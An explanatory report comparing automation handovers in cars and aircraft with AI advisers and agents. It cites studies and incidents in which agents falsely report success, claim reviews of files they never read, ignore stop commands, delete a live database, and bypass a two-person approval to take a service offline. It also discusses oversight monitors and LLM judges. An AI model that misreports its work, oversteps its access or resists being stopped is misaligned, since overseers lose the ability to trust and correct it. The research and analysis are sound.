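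The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 treaty, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. The vote did not change US law. The US regulator, NHTSA, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text, but may decline if it gives its reasons. NHTSA also asked for comments on how the draft could relate to future US rules. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets a minimum time for a takeover request.

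The new UN rules cover both cars that may ask a person to take over and cars that never do. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, states that a car of the first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must reach a safe state if nobody responds.

Regulators will rely less on fixed tests than they do under Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the new rules put more weight on how a company manages safety, how it monitors cars after sale, and its "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

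A safety case can adjust the warning time to the road and the speed, unlike a single fixed warning time. But it can also contain a wrong assumption about people, as Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS did about pilots' reaction times. Monitoring could expose such a mistake sooner if companies record late takeovers as well as crashes.

### Which failures do the rules address?

Several requirements in Regulations 157 and 171 match failures in the earlier accidents, whether or not UNECE had those cases in mind.

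| Failure | Requirement | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214: the crew did not realise that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed | Under Regulation 157, the car must signal when the system switches off, and no other system may take over routine steering or speed by itself | The driver still has to notice the signal and know what it means |
| Tempe: Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking | Under Regulation 171, partial automation must leave the car's emergency braking on | The rule covers models that need approval for sale, not experimental systems like Uber's |
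| Key Largo: Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for | Regulation 157 limits conditional automation to motorway-type roads | Under Regulation 171, partial automation need only "aim to" detect its limits |
| San Antonio: the manual left out a limit of the cruise control | Regulation 171 requires free, plain information about a system's limits | Nobody can ensure that drivers read it |
| San Antonio: the car saved no images or warning data | Regulation 157 requires a recorder whose data survive a crash | The San Antonio car had partial automation, which Regulation 157 does not cover |

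Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in a simulator, but neither regulation requires drivers to practise a takeover. UNECE suggests better driver education in its introduction to Regulation 171 but sets rules only for vehicles, so a driver's first urgent takeover may well happen on a motorway.

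## Do the lessons hold for AI advisers and AI agents?

A driver who gets a takeover request at least knows what the car was doing. People who take back work from AI systems built on language models may know much less about it. Some of these systems are advisers, such as a model that reads medical images and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Others are agents, which carry out a task, such as editing files or placing orders, and return it when they finish or fail. The lessons about missing information hold for both. An adviser may leave out the most important finding, and an agent may report that it finished work it never did.

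### Findings that an adviser leaves out

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow question makes a model omit a danger it would otherwise report. Each of 64 written radiology scenarios described both a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung or free air below the diaphragm. Four models received every scenario with three different instructions. The table shows how often their answers mentioned the life-threatening finding.

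| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

Given the second instruction, the two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up but left out the emergency in between 69% and 75% of their answers. A doctor who checked only whether the model had answered the question would have found nothing wrong. The models could report the finding, since they did so when the instruction was open. Similarly, the equipment on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* registered the loss of the satellite signal, but the chart did not show it. Both are omissions, and nothing in Shin's experiment suggests concealment.

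The models did as they were told under the third instruction, which forbids them to mention anything else. But a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule does not rule out mentioning a collapsed lung, and most doctors would expect a colleague to bring it up. Shin argues that instructions narrow people's attention too, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan.

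Shin also gave 24 of the scenarios to three more powerful models, and they differed widely in how often they omitted the emergency. GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its answers to the second instruction were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% when the instruction explicitly forbade safety warnings. Shin suggests that the models differ because their developers weighted following instructions and reporting dangers differently during training, but did not test this.

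A second model can catch what the first leaves out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original scan description and GPT-4o mini's report, and asked it to flag any critical omission. GPT-4o mini had missed the emergency in all 24 scenarios, and Claude caught it every time. Claude also raised false alerts in three of 24 scenarios without an emergency, which could burden a clinic that reads hundreds of scans a day.

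These scenarios came from templates, and language models scored the answers. Shin also had models count ribs on chest X-rays that had a star or a disc pasted onto them. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting. Two of the 12 original images turned out not to be X-rays, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

### Would a doctor notice the mistake?

Automation bias can lead a person to miss what a machine leaves out or to accept what it gets wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls these errors of omission and errors of commission.

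Dratsch and colleagues measured the second kind in an experiment published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

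Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, these radiologists had the evidence in front of them. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product may not make 12 errors in 40 after a flawless start. Advice from humans may also have the same effect. Shin cites another experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

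Showing the adviser's reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases alone, then with a language model's answer, and then with its written reasoning as well. When the model's answer was misleading, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimate is so imprecise that it gives little indication of the effect's size. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

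None of these experiments tested the situation that Shin's results raise, in which a doctor reads a report that is accurate but omits a second finding. The doctor might notice the omitted finding on the scan. But if the hospital bought the adviser to save reading time, the doctor may look less carefully.

People who routinely use an AI adviser may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of doctors whose hospitals introduced AI for some colonoscopies. Before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the drop.

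Gan and Gan also model an organisation that pays for human practice only while the errors it prevents are worth the cost. The better the automated checker, the fewer errors an extra hour of practice prevents, so the organisation pays for less. In their numerical example, people working with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while it works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. The mechanism resembles Bainbridge's final irony, that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training.

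### What goes wrong when an agent acts

An AI adviser's mistake usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone sees the mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases in which something went wrong between a deployed AI system and the people using or encountering it. The researchers grouped similar breakdowns into 12 types, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also noted whether a person had taken part in each step or the agent had worked largely by itself.

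The table shows the four types closest to the accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Agent worked largely by itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 | A coding agent reversed a login check, which blocked the right people, and the fault reached more than 170 apps |
| People see the problem but have no time to act | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
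| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 42 | 17 | An agent kept deleting emails despite repeated stop commands from its user's phone |
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |

These counts do not show how common each failure is. The databases depend largely on press reports, so they miss problems that companies caught internally or never noticed. About two-thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots.

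Still, 54 of the 60 cases without time to act involved agents working largely by themselves, as one would expect if people see the result only after the agent has taken several actions in a row. A faster warning would not have saved the database. Bainbridge's rule was that protection against failures that take only seconds must be automatic. For an agent, this means setting limits on its actions before it starts.

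In the database case, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the people in charge relied on a system without fully knowing what it could do. The agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that the company had for managing its web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete the live database.

Wang and colleagues found all 12 types at both levels of autonomy. They conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of failures more than it removes them. Their finding supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because they developed the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases.

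### When "done" does not mean done

An agent usually hands a task back with a message that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares these messages with what happened in the software. One set of tests, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated personal apps and checks the apps' database, so the score does not depend on how the agent describes its work. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false report of success.

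This is a share of failures, not of all tasks. At this rate, an agent that failed 10 of 100 tasks would falsely report success on 7 or 8 of those 10. The person receiving the reports would see about 98 successes and have no easy way to tell which were false.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In these runs, agents were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted. *From Language to Action* (2026) likewise found that models could report success after failing in a simulation of household-style robot control, although one model completed both test tasks every time.

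An agent can report "done" without measuring the result. At best, its message is like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which correctly showed the command sent to the valve but not the valve's actual position. The message can be less informative than the light, because a person can't rely on it even to learn what the agent tried to do. In AppWorld, some agents read the data, changed nothing and then reported success. In the file reviews, some reports contradicted the agent's own record of what it had opened.

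A state indication is often easier to get for software than for a valve. A program can query the database, run a test or list the files the agent opened, and show the result next to the agent's message. Somebody still has to choose the right thing to measure, since a test that only checks whether a file exists will pass even if the file is empty.

Asking another language model to judge whether the agent succeeded is less dependable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treated confident wording, or a long series of actions, as evidence of success. They are like a second operator looking at the same light. Shin's second model had an advantage because it could reread the original scan description instead of having to rely on the first model's report.

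These studies measured a mismatch between models' reports and the results. This is evidence that the reporting was unreliable, but it does not establish that any model meant to deceive its user.

### What should a handover report contain?

Even an accurate "done" is a poor handover if the next person has to continue the work. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tried to produce a better report by combining two incomplete sources, an automatic log and the account of the person who had been doing the task. Their system works in five steps:

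1. It collects the log of events and the person's written report.
2. It turns both into short facts in the same format, such as "Lily is in Room 1" or "Lily needs medication". A language model helps to interpret the written report.
3. It compares the facts and marks each as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict.
4. It removes facts that later events have made out of date. If Lily has received her medication, she no longer needs it.
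5. A language model writes a report from what remains, with the unfinished tasks first.

To test it, 13 students played a computer game loosely based on a hospital ward. They had ten minutes to fetch medication and carry messages for five patients, and were interrupted by a memory game. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so some of what the patients needed appeared only in the students' reports.

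The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. Both figures are in units based on the game's map and rules.

| Report | Median effort saved | Median cost of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 159 | 136 |
| Log alone, processed by the system | Less than with both sources | 0 |
| Both sources, processed by the system | 549 | 46 |
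| Both sources, given to a language model in one prompt | Not significantly different from the system | 180 |

Combining the sources saved the most effort but brought in the students' mistakes, since nobody could check a misremembered conversation against the log. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a single prompt did about as well as the five steps and produced no more false statements than they did. The five-step method may therefore matter less for accuracy as models improve, but it still lets a person inspect where each fact came from and which facts conflict. The finished reports did not include these labels, so a successor would not have seen which statements were unconfirmed.

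In the experiment, nobody took over the game using the reports, and the outgoing worker was always a person. Applying the method to an AI agent would mean comparing the agent's summary with a log of its actions. That seems a sensible way to catch false reports of success, but the experiment did not test it.

About 35% of the clauses in the students' reports gave advice, such as dealing with one patient at a time, but the scoring ignored it. A report limited to confirmed facts would leave out this advice, just as a checklist may leave out an experienced operator's sense of what is likely to go wrong next.

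### Where the comparison with cockpits weakens

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes. Pilots can learn them, a display can show which one is active, and Rushby's program could check every combination in a small model of an autopilot. Nobody can list the modes of a language model, because its behaviour depends on the wording of a request and on everything else in its input. In one of Shin's tests, adding one question about the nodule cut mentions of the emergency from 100% to almost zero. This change was as sharp as a change of mode, but no display could have shown it because nobody had defined the mode.

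Part of an agent's behaviour depends on settings that people choose. A company decides which files an agent can change, whether it must ask before spending money, and how long it can work before reporting back. An interface can display these settings much as a cockpit displays an autopilot mode. The user can then see which actions the agent is allowed to take, but can't tell from the settings which of them it will take.

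A language model's explanations are also less trustworthy than an autopilot's. Engineers can program an autopilot to display the condition that made it disconnect, such as a disagreement between sensors. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not reflect how the answer arose. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the model with the highest rate of false success in one set of tests, 79%, wrote out its reasoning at length, but used it to justify the claim that the task was complete instead of checking it. Such text can be wrong about the result, which is reason enough not to use it as a check. The tests do not show what happened inside the model.

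An airliner has two pilots, while one person may supervise many AI agents. Suppose 20 agents each send their supervisor a request every ten minutes, and each request takes a minute to review properly. The supervisor then has 20 minutes of work every ten minutes, and must either fall behind or approve requests without reading them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to correct them while the agents work. They suggest setting limits on the agents' actions in advance and revising those limits after seeing how the agents behave. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test how many agents one person can supervise.

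The comparison can also make agents look harder to supervise than they are. Many handover problems in aviation come from a lack of time, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its pilots work out what is wrong. Companies that use agents can often give people more time. A coding agent can usually wait overnight for an answer, and if it works on a copy of the data, a person can throw away the result. Companies lose this advantage if they let agents delete the only copy of something.

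### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some systems used in recruitment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

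These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Many general-purpose coding agents will probably fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not apply to every kind of agent in Wang and colleagues' collection.

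Baum and Laux distinguish between a "gate", where nothing happens until a person approves it, and a "switch", where the system carries on unless a person intervenes. They argue that neither position is enough for the oversight Article 14 requires, because the person must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. For example, a clerk who approves every recommendation in two seconds is at a gate but provides little oversight.

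Critics doubt that organisations will provide more than this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since it can make a system sound safe without specifying what the person does. The paper cites Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. It also cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that many approaches to AI safety shift responsibility to front-line developers or users. The person who signed the approval could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the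 blame for a failure they had little control over.

An incident at Amazon's cloud computing business shows that a check can be required but not enforced. Its rules required two people to approve changes to live systems. According to the reports Wang and colleagues collected, an AI coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed this requirement, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The company tightened its review requirements afterwards.

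The critics' case is stronger against careless uses of human oversight than against Article 14 itself, which requires effective oversight. A nominal check shouldn't meet that requirement, but regulators would need evidence of how well the overseers perform. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how organisations should maintain people's competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that competence.

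Older industries have more specific rules. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan propose measuring how many known errors people detect with and without the automated checker. A hospital could do this by adding scans with a confirmed diagnosis to a radiologist's normal work and attaching a wrong AI suggestion to some of them.
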